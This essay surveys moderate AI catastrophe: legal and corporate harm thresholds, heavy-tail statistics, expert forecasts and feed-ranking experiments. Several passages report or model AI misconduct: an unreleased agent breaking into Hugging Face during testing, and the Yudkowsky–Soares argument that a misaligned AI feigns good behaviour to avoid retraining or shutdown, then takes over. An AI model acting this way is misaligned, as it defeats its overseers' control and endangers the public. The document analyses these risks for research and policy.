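# Moderate AI catastrophe: which harms short of extinction are plausible, how to prevent them, and how to still reach a good future

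## What counts as a moderate AI catastrophe

A moderate AI catastrophe is harm from artificial intelligence that is far worse than an ordinary accident, and possibly as bad as history's worst wars and oppressions, but from which humanity can still recover. An existential catastrophe, by contrast, is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Legislators, AI companies and academics set very different thresholds for catastrophe within the moderate range. These thresholds determine which dangers a company must assess before it releases a model.

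If an AI system caused a week-long power failure across several countries, water pumps would stop. Hospitals would run on diesel for as long as tankers could deliver it, and people who rely on medical equipment at home would be in danger from the first night. Card payments and refrigeration would fail. Most people would go back to work once engineers restored the grid. Such a blackout would be much more serious than a chatbot inventing a refund policy and much less serious than human extinction. Harms between those two extremes vary enormously in severity, and the blackout would rank fairly low among them.

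One plausible cause of a moderate catastrophe is an AI agent, an AI system that carries out many steps with software tools and little human direction. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that one such agent, an unreleased OpenAI model, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. The strongest agents run on frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. Recommender systems are older and narrower. They choose what each user of a site or app sees next, usually to increase the time or attention the user gives it. They are unlikely to cause a blackout, but they matter a good deal for harms that develop slowly.

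### Chapman's middle range

The phrase "moderate apocalypses" comes from *Better without AI* (2023), by David Chapman, a writer and former AI researcher. He means events less bad than the end of the world, but possibly worse than disasters that kill a few million people. The book's blurb, which the MetaFilter user chavenet (2025) quoted in *Moderate apocalypses*, gives the upper end as "our history's worst wars and oppressions". The lower end is vaguer, because "possibly worse" leaves room for events that kill fewer than a few million people.

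Chapman argues that AI ethics and AI safety had both neglected the harms that fall between their subjects. He describes AI ethics as concerned with states and powerful corporations that use present technology to categorise people unfairly, especially where this repeats old patterns of discrimination. AI safety deals with hypothetical future systems that could cause extinction. He thinks it is wrong to dismiss either concern, though it is easy to see the first as insignificant and the second as improbable. He writes about the broad range of harms in between, which he believes are more consequential than unfair categorisation and more likely than extinction.

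Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) described a similar division, an apparent conflict between people concerned mainly with the immediate harms of AI and people concerned more with the potential risks of powerful future systems, and found that it still shaped public debate. This division is by time, whereas Chapman's is by size. A present-day system could contribute to a war, for example, while the worst harm from a future one might be discrimination. People who sort AI risks into "now" and "later" will therefore tend to overlook large harms from existing systems, which are much of what Chapman wrote about.

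### From fifty casualties to extinction

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, contains the clearest legal number. In the text of the statute, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI laws, a "catastrophic risk" is a material risk, of a kind the developer could foresee, that a frontier model will contribute substantially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to property losses above $1 billion. The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must have done one of the following:

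- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

"Frontier model" also has a technical meaning in the statute: a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations.

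Oddly, whether the blackout meets these conditions depends on its cause, even if the outage and the death toll are the same. If an agent built on a frontier model spreads through grid control systems on its own, the event qualifies once it injures enough people or ruins enough property. If criminals direct the same attack step by step using the model, then on a plain reading it does not qualify, because humans were overseeing the conduct and the weapon was not chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. A blackout caused by a fault in a grid operator's own small forecasting program doesn't qualify either.

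New York's lawmakers reached the same figure by lowering a higher one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two states, put the original threshold for "critical harm" at 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damages. The amendment, published by the New York State Senate, lowers the number to more than fifty people killed or seriously injured. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the new definition matches California's, including the requirement that the harm arise from a single incident. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California had also lowered its threshold from an earlier version of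 SB 53, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed when the threshold was more than 100 people.

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", a category based on what a model can do, with no minimum death toll. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide to meeting those duties. According to a statement on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website by the drafters of the code's safety chapter, the core of the definition is capability equal to or beyond that of the most advanced models, with a training threshold of 10^25 operations. The drafters expected the definition to cover about 5 to 15 providers.

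In European law, the severity of an AI incident matters mainly after it has happened. A single death is enough to make an incident "serious" under the AI Act. Two of the reporting deadlines, according to the law firm BCLP's *The EU’s General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, are five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two days when a model has led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Lawyers could disagree about whether a blackout that ends after a week was irreversible.

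Companies set higher thresholds in their own policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses to decide whether a model needs special safeguards, defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Suppose the blackout hits countries with a combined output of $5 trillion a year, or about $96 billion a week, and stops half of it. The week's loss would be about $50 billion. That is below OpenAI's financial threshold, so the event would count as severe only if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people.

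Yet OpenAI also uses the lower threshold. On 28 May 2026 it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with the new laws. The framework defines systemic risk to include contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from one incident. OpenAI notes there that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. The Preparedness Framework's monetary threshold is at least two hundred times higher. That threshold may soon change. As Constantin reported, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates to December 2023. No successor to version 2, published in April 2025, seems to have come out since.

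Academic thresholds for a global catastrophe start roughly at Chapman's reference point. In their introduction to the essay collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković excluded an event with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage, included one with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, and left the range between them vague. Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues set a much higher threshold in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, about a tenth of the world's population, or some 800 million people today. The upper limit is extinction, which would kill all eight billion or so.

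| Level | People | Money | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incident, EU AI Act | 1 death | no figure | starts a duty to report |
| Catastrophic risk, SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | more than 50 dead or seriously injured | more than $1 billion in property | single incident, listed conduct |
| Severe harm, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | thousands dead or gravely injured | hundreds of billions of dollars | further criteria decide what OpenAI tracks |
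| Chapman's reference point | a few million dead | no figure | less bad than the end of the world |
| Global catastrophe, Bostrom and Ćirković | 10 million dead | $10 trillion | lower cases left vague |
| Global catastrophe, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | about 800 million dead | no figure | or comparable impact |
| Extinction | everyone | not applicable | no recovery |

The Californian and New York threshold is 60,000 times lower than three million deaths. It is a minimum, so SB 53 would cover an AI-assisted epidemic that killed five million people as well as a gas attack with 51 victims. A low minimum is sensible because a company that looks for routes to fifty deaths will mostly examine the same weapons and kinds of attack that could kill millions. But a single threshold gives nobody a reason to treat the epidemic and the gas attack differently. SB 53 allows developers to set several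 tiers of capability threshold but does not require it.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does have a tier that overlaps with Chapman's range. A model reaches this tier if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological threat, which, according to the framework, could kill millions of people. OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

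### Size, recovery and speed

A ladder of this kind mistakenly treats severity as one quantity. The word "moderate" can lead to the same mistake, because it can refer to the number of people harmed, to the chance of recovery afterwards, or to neither clearly.

A death toll can understate how many people are harmed. A government that used AI to watch and imprison its critics might kill few people and still ruin the lives of many millions. Chapman's range explicitly includes oppression, which deaths and dollars measure badly. The American statutes are also a poor fit here because SB 53 excludes risks from the lawful activity of the federal government, and national governments have been mainly responsible for the wars and oppression that Chapman uses for comparison. The EU's definition of systemic risk is broader on this point, since it covers effects on fundamental rights and on society as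 a whole.

People can recover from a moderate catastrophe but not from an existential one, and the death toll alone does not determine whether recovery is possible. A disaster that killed a billion people but left the rest able to rebuild would not be existential, though it would be far worse than any war in history and "moderate" would be the wrong word for it. A worldwide regime that took power almost without bloodshed could be existential if nobody could ever remove it. A situation that is almost impossible to reverse is known as lock-in. Even for small events, it is difficult to forecast whether recovery will be possible. The week-long blackout is recoverable if the attackers only switched equipment off. If they destroyed large transformers, which can take many months to replace, the blackout would last for months, and the damage to food, medicine and public order would be much harder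 to limit.

Some definitions also depend on how quickly the harm happens. SB 53 counts harm from a single incident, so a hundred separate incidents that killed forty people each would not meet its threshold, despite 4,000 deaths in total. OpenAI tracks a category of risk only if the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it immediately or that it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists. A gradual loss of jobs, or of trust in elections, would usually fail this test because a remedy would still look feasible at each stage. Researchers call danger that builds up in this way accumulative risk, and it could do as much harm as a sudden disaster without anyone ever having to report it.

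### Is the middle still neglected?

Chapman's complaint was somewhat overstated even in 2023. Bostrom and Ćirković had discussed disasters with ten million deaths fifteen years earlier, although AI was only one of their topics. The complaint was fairer as a description of AI policy. When Chapman's book appeared, OpenAI had no Preparedness Framework, and neither California nor New York had a law on catastrophic risk from frontier models.

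The complaint of neglect is now out of date for sudden disasters. The statutes and company documents in the table deal mainly with engineered disease, large cyberattacks and AI systems that escape control. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) reports that the company paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Such measures may or may not be enough, but they show that a leading company will delay its products because of these dangers.

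The complaint is stronger for the harm that concerned Chapman most, the effect of recommender systems on what people believe and whether they can still understand one another. SB 53 applies to broad, adaptable models, which recommender systems generally are not. They would also have trouble meeting OpenAI's criteria, had anyone proposed them. One criterion is that the outcome be "net new", meaning that nobody could have produced it with the tools of about 2021, and by then recommender systems had been shaping what people read and watched for years. Another is that evaluators can measure the relevant capability in a model, which is hard to do when the damage arises from millions of people using a product over a decade. Both criteria have a sensible purpose, since a company can't track every harm well and they keep attention on what a new model adds. But together they exclude a large harm because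 it is already familiar.

These schemes have been inconsistent about persuasion by language models. When OpenAI announced version 2 in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it moved persuasion out of the framework and into other policies. European rules then brought it back as "harmful manipulation", one of the four risk categories in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI sets out three tiers of danger each for cyberattack, weapons, and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The argument has some merit, because an influence campaign shows up in the behaviour of many accounts and might never appear in a test of the model alone. But without tiers, there is no stated level of manipulation capability at which OpenAI would hold a model back.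 The EU's Digital Services Act partly fills this gap by requiring the largest online platforms to assess the risks their recommender systems pose to society.

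## Whether moderate catastrophe is likelier than extinction

Chapman's claim that middle-range harms are more likely than extinction is partly true by definition. A disaster that kills everyone also kills at least a million people, so the chance of at least a million deaths cannot be lower than the chance of extinction. A stronger claim worth testing is that disasters that kill millions but leave humanity able to recover are, in total, more probable than disasters from which it could not recover.

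Besides extinction, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists an irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent human disempowerment as outcomes from which humanity could not recover. Chapman could therefore be right about extinction but wrong about existential catastrophe as a whole.

### The record of wars, accidents and cyberattacks

No AI system has killed a million people, so nobody can estimate the odds from past AI catastrophes. Statisticians have used records of other kinds of disaster to estimate severity distributions, which give the probability that a harm reaches each size. The tail, the part of the distribution that covers the largest harms, matters most here. Adult height has a thin tail; no adult is ten times as tall as another. In a heavy tail, some events are a thousand times larger than the typical one, and a few of them account for most of the total damage.

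A common description of a heavy tail is a power law:

P(size ≥ x) = (m / x)^α

m is the smallest size at which the pattern holds, and α is the tail index. A lower index means a heavier tail. If α is 1, harms at least ten times as large are a tenth as likely. If α is 0.5, the probability falls with the square root of the size, so a harm has to be a hundred times as large to be a tenth as likely. When α is 1 or less, the average size has no stable value, because a single new event can be large enough to raise it sharply.

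The chance that a war exceeds a given death toll falls roughly with the square root of that toll. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, examined 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The median war killed 7,900 people in battle, and the Second World War killed 16.6 million, about 2,100 times as many. For wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, the tail index is about 0.53, which means that a war that passes 7,000 deaths has about a 1.6% chance of growing as large as the Second World War. Roughly half of the 95 wars passed that mark, so the expected number of wars that large is about one, which matches the record.

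*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) covers a much longer period, with 565 armed conflicts since AD 1, and finds a tail so heavy that the average death toll appears infinite. The true average is finite because no war can kill more people than are alive, so any estimate of it has to account for that limit.

Clauset and colleagues also explain the enormous wars, by treating each year's death toll as the previous year's multiplied by a random factor. In civil wars the toll often stayed level from one year to the next, but a tenfold or even hundredfold rise was about as likely as a fall of the same proportion. A few wars escalate several times and become huge. Civil wars tend to de-escalate once they are very large, which limits their final size, while wars between states carry a persistent risk of further escalation. This difference matters for AI because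 a computer worm or an engineered epidemic also grows by multiplication. Whether it ends in the middle range depends on whether the forces that slow it get stronger as it spreads.

Accidents and cyberattacks have heavy tails too. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) estimates a tail index near 0.7 for losses above $30 million from nuclear incidents between 1957 and 2011. Safety analysis had predicted a lighter tail with a stable average. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses and 0.7 to 1.2 for banks' operational losses. According to *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021), cyber losses lack a stable average in nearly every business sector and risk category, which could make them uninsurable.

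A power law can break down at the sizes that matter for this question. In *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022), 5% of losses exceeded $10 million, 1.4% exceeded $100 million and 0.17% exceeded $1 billion. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in size would cut the probability by the same factor. Here the first cuts it by a factor of 3.6 and the second by a factor of 8, so the largest losses are rarer than a power law fitted to the smaller ones would predict. Nuclear accidents deviate in the opposite direction. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) concludes that the largest are "dragon kings", events too big even for the heavy tail that fits the others. This may be because a different mechanism takes over once an accident gets bad enough.

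### Why the likeliest disaster may not matter most

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance of an AI disaster that kills at least 1 million people, and that the chance of at least a given number of deaths is inversely proportional to the square root of that number. The chance of at least 100 million deaths is then 1%, because 100 million is a hundred times larger and the square root of 100 is 10. So 90% of these disasters would kill between 1 million and 100 million people. The formula also gives a 0.11% chance of at least 8 billion deaths, which counts as extinction because there are only about 8 billion people.

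To get the expected deaths, multiply each possible death toll by its probability and add up the results.

| Deaths | Probability | Share of cases | Expected deaths | Share of expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million to 100 million | 9% | 90% | 0.9 million | 5% |
| 100 million to just under 8 billion | 0.89% | 9% | 7.9 million | 45% |
| Everyone | 0.11% | 1% | 8.9 million | 50% |

Disasters in the top row kill 10 million people on average. Extinction is about 80 times less likely but kills 800 times as many people, so it accounts for ten times as many expected deaths. This result is sensitive to the tail index. With an index of 1, the top row would account for 99% of cases and 46% of expected deaths. Counting people who would otherwise have been born later would give extinction more weight.

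Heavy tails support Chapman's claim about likelihood, but they also mean that rare extremes can account for most of the expected harm. So the most likely kind of disaster isn't necessarily the most important kind to prevent. Expected deaths don't settle priorities either, since there may be a cheap way to reduce a smaller risk and no known way to reduce a larger one.

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, 2023) objects to giving extinction priority on this kind of reasoning and compares it to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because damnation would be infinitely bad, however unlikely it is. An infinite harm outweighs everything else at any probability above zero. The calculation above avoids that problem because it counts extinction as 8 billion deaths, a finite number, so a low enough probability would make extinction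 a minor part of the total. But the 0.11% comes from extending a curve far beyond any event on record, and if the true figure were a hundred times lower, extinction would contribute only about 1% of the expected deaths.

### What forecasters expect

Instead of extrapolating, researchers can ask people for their own probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the 169 participants were experts on particular risks and superforecasters. Superforecasters have a record of accurate predictions, mainly on short-range political and economic questions. Participants worked partly in teams and could win prizes for good written reasons. Since nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the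 others would say. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining.

| Group and date | AI catastrophe | AI extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, by 2050 | 0.73% | 0.03% | 4% |
| AI experts, by 2050 | 5% | 1.1% | 22% |
| Superforecasters, by 2100 | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
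| AI experts, by 2100 | 12% | 3% | 25% |

The forecasts are medians from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. The last column divides one median by another, so it is only a rough guide. It suggests that both groups thought a disaster that killed 800 million people would probably leave far more than 5,000 survivors. In the invented example, extinction makes up 32% of disasters on that scale because the probability falls with the square root of the death toll. The forecasters expected it to fall slightly faster.

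The participants did not set their priorities by probability alone. Superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, almost twice their estimate for an AI catastrophe. Yet when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers between the risks, they gave AI the largest share.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) has newer results, from a survey run between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The lowest-threshold question was whether an AI-driven event would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the public at 35%. The institute also asked about an AI catastrophe, again defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. If AI progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant,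 the median expert gave this a 1% chance by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks, the figures rise to 5% and 10%. The institute's summary has no figure for extinction.

According to the median expert, the smaller event is between 12 and 62 times as likely as the catastrophe by 2050. Most of Chapman's range lies between the two thresholds. A disaster that killed five million people would far exceed the threshold for the smaller event but fall short of the catastrophe threshold by a factor of 160.

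Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) set a threshold inside that gap in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts to assign probabilities to five levels of severity for each of 24 AI risks over the next five years. The experts answered in three rounds and could revise their ratings after seeing other people's reasons. The top level is more than 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Without new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching it. They gave dangerous AI capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, a 21.5% chance.

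These numbers are hard to reconcile with the institute's survey. Its experts gave the smaller event a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happened at all, a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031, which implies about a 16% chance by 2031. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave a higher probability, over a slightly shorter period, to a single risk causing much greater harm. The definitions explain part of the difference, because that study's top level of harm also covers the collapse of democracy or privacy, among other harms. The study also reports averages, which a few very high answers can raise, while the institute reports medians.

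MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap* can't settle whether a catastrophe that kills more than 1 million people is likelier than extinction, because its severity scale puts both in the same top level. An expert who expected two million deaths and one who expected extinction would have given the same answer.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of 172 questions from 2022 that could be scored. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to the results that AI systems achieved on four benchmarks, and experts had given 24.6%. The superforecasters had also said that their extinction estimates depended on AI progress. Those who answered a follow-up survey put the probability of extinction by 2100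 at 0.225%, or 1% if AI able to replace human labour arrived by 2070. Faster progress should therefore raise their estimates, though to nowhere near 50%.

The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between accuracy on short-range questions and beliefs about long-range risk, so experts' better short-range accuracy doesn't show that they are more reliable about extinction. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that experts consistently overestimate dangers from their own field, and that forecasts more than ten years ahead are almost useless for policy. The remaining disagreement is very large. In the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which brought together 22 people with opposing views, the concerned group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

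Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), published separate estimates in 2023 for deaths and loss of control. He gave a 22% chance of takeover, in which AI systems that don't share human values end up governing the world, with 15 points for systems that humans build and 7 for later systems that AI builds. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of AI making human labour obsolete, with 11 points for takeover and 9 for other causes, such as more destructive wars. He gave a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future in that period, which combines the 22% for takeover, the 9% for deaths without takeover and 15% for other routes, such as a permanent dystopia. He called the numbers best guesses that varied from day to day.

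Takeover thus has a much larger share than Chapman's view would suggest, and most people stay alive in about half of takeovers. Christiano gave no estimate for a disaster that kills millions and leaves humanity free to recover. But if 46% of futures go irreversibly wrong, a moderate catastrophe would have to happen in more than 85% of the remaining 54%, which include all the good futures, to be more likely than an irreversible one. Chapman's claim is much easier to defend if it concerns extinction alone, because Christiano put the chance of most humans dying within those ten years at 20%, and extinction could be no more likely than that.

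On balance, the forecasts suggest that recoverable disasters are more likely than extinction, though nobody has a good estimate of how much more likely. The forecasts don't show whether such disasters are more likely than existential catastrophe in the wider sense.

### Do outcomes cluster at the extremes?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would reject the smooth curve. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that training cannot give an AI system exactly the goals its developers want, so a very capable system will probably want something else. While the system is weaker than humanity, it has a reason to behave well, because people would retrain it or shut it down if they noticed its different goals. Once it is strong enough to win, stopping halfway would be a mistake, since the survivors could fight back or build a rival. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking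 that AI systems which try to escape in the lab today are not close to succeeding, but that if much smarter ones rearrange the world for their own purposes, "we die as a side effect". If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, there would be a series of small incidents and then extinction, with little in between.

Olle Haggstrom, in *How humanity could survive the AI crisis* (2026), is less certain that the worst will happen but divides the possibilities in a similar way. He thinks there is a real risk of extinction by the early 2030s and describes three main ways to avoid it: a technical obstacle stops AI progress, alignment turns out to be easy, or people halt the race to build superintelligence. He doesn't list a large AI disaster that humanity survives.

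If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the severity distribution has a spike at its upper end, like the dragon kings among nuclear accidents. Chapman could still be right about likelihood. If we add a separate 3% chance of extinction, the AI experts' figure from 2022, to the invented example, disasters that kill 1 to 100 million people are still almost three times as likely as extinction, but their share of expected deaths drops from 5% to about 0.3%. Extinction becomes more likely than those disasters only if the spike is about 9% or more. The disagreement is therefore about the size of the spike, and there are three main reasons to think it might be small.

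One reason moderate catastrophe may be likelier than extinction is that AI systems may have uneven abilities. *The bullseye framework*, as one reader restated it, argues that AI systems will probably stay specialised as they grow, just as no single person is best at everything. A system that was superb at finding software flaws might black out a continent without being able to run a power station afterwards. Richards and colleagues point out that AI also needs people to mine metals, build chip factories and maintain power plants, and they expect robotics to advance more slowly than software.

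Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a clever system would know it wasn't ready and would wait. In their book's fictional scenario, an AI refrains from killing everyone while it still needs human labour. It releases a disease that causes cancer, and people give it more computing power to look for cures. So even their story includes a catastrophe that doesn't immediately kill everyone, though the victims misunderstand it. But waiting takes patience and an accurate idea of one's own strength, and a badly trained system could attack too early.

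Recent evidence weakens the argument from uneven ability. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given that result a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. This shows that a gap in ability can close much sooner than informed people expect, although mathematics is different from factory work.

Human misuse is a better reason to expect moderate catastrophe, because it doesn't require Yudkowsky and Soares to be wrong about superintelligence. People who use AI as a weapon usually want something that requires survivors, such as territory, ransom money or obedience. They may still lose control of what they start, as has happened in past wars. Accidents with ordinary AI systems are another reason. Richards and colleagues think that AI in charge of nuclear weapons is more likely to cause mass death if it is flawed and not very intelligent.

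In the 2026 survey, forecasters most often expected a major harm event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. None of these requires an AI that can outwit all of humanity. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters considered human-caused epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths. The experts thought such an epidemic would become substantially more likely if language models passed certain tests of ability.

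People may also detect a dangerous system and contain it before the harm becomes extreme. Richards and colleagues describe several points on the way to extinction at which people could step in, such as when they automate supply chains or decide to give AI control of weapons. Some forecasters in the 2026 survey expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before a tenth of humanity had died.

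Companies and governments did take such steps in 2026, but some came late. OpenAI announced a rewrite of its safety rules only after one of its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and it later held back a newer model. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model, and on 12 June the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had already been released.

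These cases are good evidence that people can limit the harm from present systems, but weak evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares, who also expect today's systems to fail when they try to escape. A more informative measure would be how quickly developers notice unauthorised behaviour in each new generation of models. If they take longer with each generation, the clustering argument becomes more plausible, even if every incident so far has done little damage.

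## Recommendation, persuasion and the loss of shared understanding

Chapman's central scenario starts with software that picks posts for people to read and ends with social collapse or war. It has six steps:

1. A company trains a recommender system to hold people's attention.
2. The system learns which content gets a reaction from which people.
3. Politicians, newspapers and ordinary users change what they produce to suit it.
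4. Political conflict hardens.
5. Governments and other institutions take decisions that nobody can explain, including the people in charge.
6. Institutions collapse, or the conflict turns into war.

Arnold's *Fluidity*, an audiobook of Chapman's text, summarises the chapters on this scenario. Chapman believes the decay of critical institutions is already well under way.

### How this could happen without anyone intending it

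A recommender system gives each post a score for each user. In simplified form:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(share)

Each P is the estimated probability that the user will react in that way, and each w is a weight the company chooses. The feed shows the posts with the highest scores first. The user then reacts or scrolls past, and training adjusts the estimates.

Suppose a town council plans a bus lane. One post sets out the cost and expected journey times, and a particular user has a 1% chance of replying to it. Another post accuses the council of hating drivers, and the same user has a 4% chance of replying. Software that ranks posts only by the chance of a reply will show that user the accusation first, even if it wasn't designed to take sides on bus lanes or make anyone angry.

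A councillor notices that her angry posts reach more people, so she writes more of them, and her opponents do the same. The local newspaper depends on visitors from social media, so it rewrites its headlines. They all want ordinary things like votes and readers, but together they could turn a traffic dispute into a lasting feud. Chapman calls the belief systems that arise this way artificial ideologies. Recommender systems create them by accident, and he thinks they could cause social collapse.

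Chapman argues that agency need not be human-like to be dangerous. An influenza virus, for example, spreads without wanting anything. His scenario therefore doesn't depend on whether an AI system could hide its goals and wait for a chance to take over, which was central to the argument about extinction.

The later steps don't need an AI with intentions either. An official who relies on a model to rank options might be unable to say why one came first. Chapman imagines governments taking radical actions that make no sense to their own leaders, and companies unable to understand their own strategies. In this scenario, once-respected sources would publish persuasive nonsense. People might then revolt against the machines and destroy systems they need to survive.

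Few people dispute that Instagram and TikTok use complicated mathematics to give people more of what their behaviour shows they like. *The Hacking of Culture and the Creation of Socio-Technical Debt*, a 2024 essay, reduces public accounts of how the platforms work to this idea. It is harder to say how these recommendations affect people's politics.

### Experiments on feeds

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. As *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) recounts, the change altered the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

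Gauthier and colleagues suspected that switching an algorithm off might be the wrong test, because the algorithm could already have had a lasting effect. In 2023, X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, so the researchers could run an experiment without the company's help. They randomly assigned US users to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study.

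About 1,200 of them had been using the chronological feed beforehand. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative in several opinions than those who stayed. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. They were 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky, the Ukrainian president. Among the 3,759 who had started on the algorithmic feed, switching it off changed none of these opinions.

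This seems to be because the algorithm introduced people to conservative activists, and some people followed them and kept following them after the algorithm was gone. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't switch. Meta's result is therefore weaker evidence of harmlessness than it appears, since years of ranking could have shaped its users' feeds before the experiment began.

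Across all the questions on policy and current events, switching the algorithm on shifted opinion by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the range to about the 55th percentile. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that effects of this size are small by the usual conventions, but that they appeared after just seven weeks and people have used such feeds for years. Nobody knows whether the effect keeps growing. The estimate also comes from a minority of users who had avoided the default feed and may differ from other users.

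One of the study's null results counts against Chapman's scenario. Switching the algorithm on or off had no significant effect on affective polarisation (hostility towards the opposing party) or on which party people supported. A summary from the University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, suggests that deep political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues. That may be true, but the experiment can't show it because it lasted only seven weeks.

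A second experiment on X did change how people felt about the other party. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) had 1,256 users install a browser extension that rearranged their feeds during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw before the intervention.

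For a week, the extension pushed these posts far down one group's feeds and added more of them to another's. The first group saw 91% fewer of the posts than its control group and felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 0-to-100 scale. The second group saw 23% more than its control group and felt 2.48 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, and the true effects could be close to zero or nearly twice as large.

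Piccardi and colleagues compare these shifts to about three years of rising hostility in American society. The comparison helps show the size of the shifts but gives little indication of how long they last. If every week of extra hostile posts took off another 2.48 degrees, someone who started at 50 would reach zero in about 20 weeks, which is implausible. The changes in anger and sadness appeared in short surveys within the feed but not in the survey afterwards, so they probably faded quickly.

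The two experiments on X are compatible. Hostile posts can make people dislike the other side more, but X's ordinary ranking may add too few of them, compared with a chronological feed, to have a measurable effect. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, so a system that maximises engagement probably shows people more politics. But hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. This fits poorly with Chapman's scenario, in which the system learns that hostility increases engagement.

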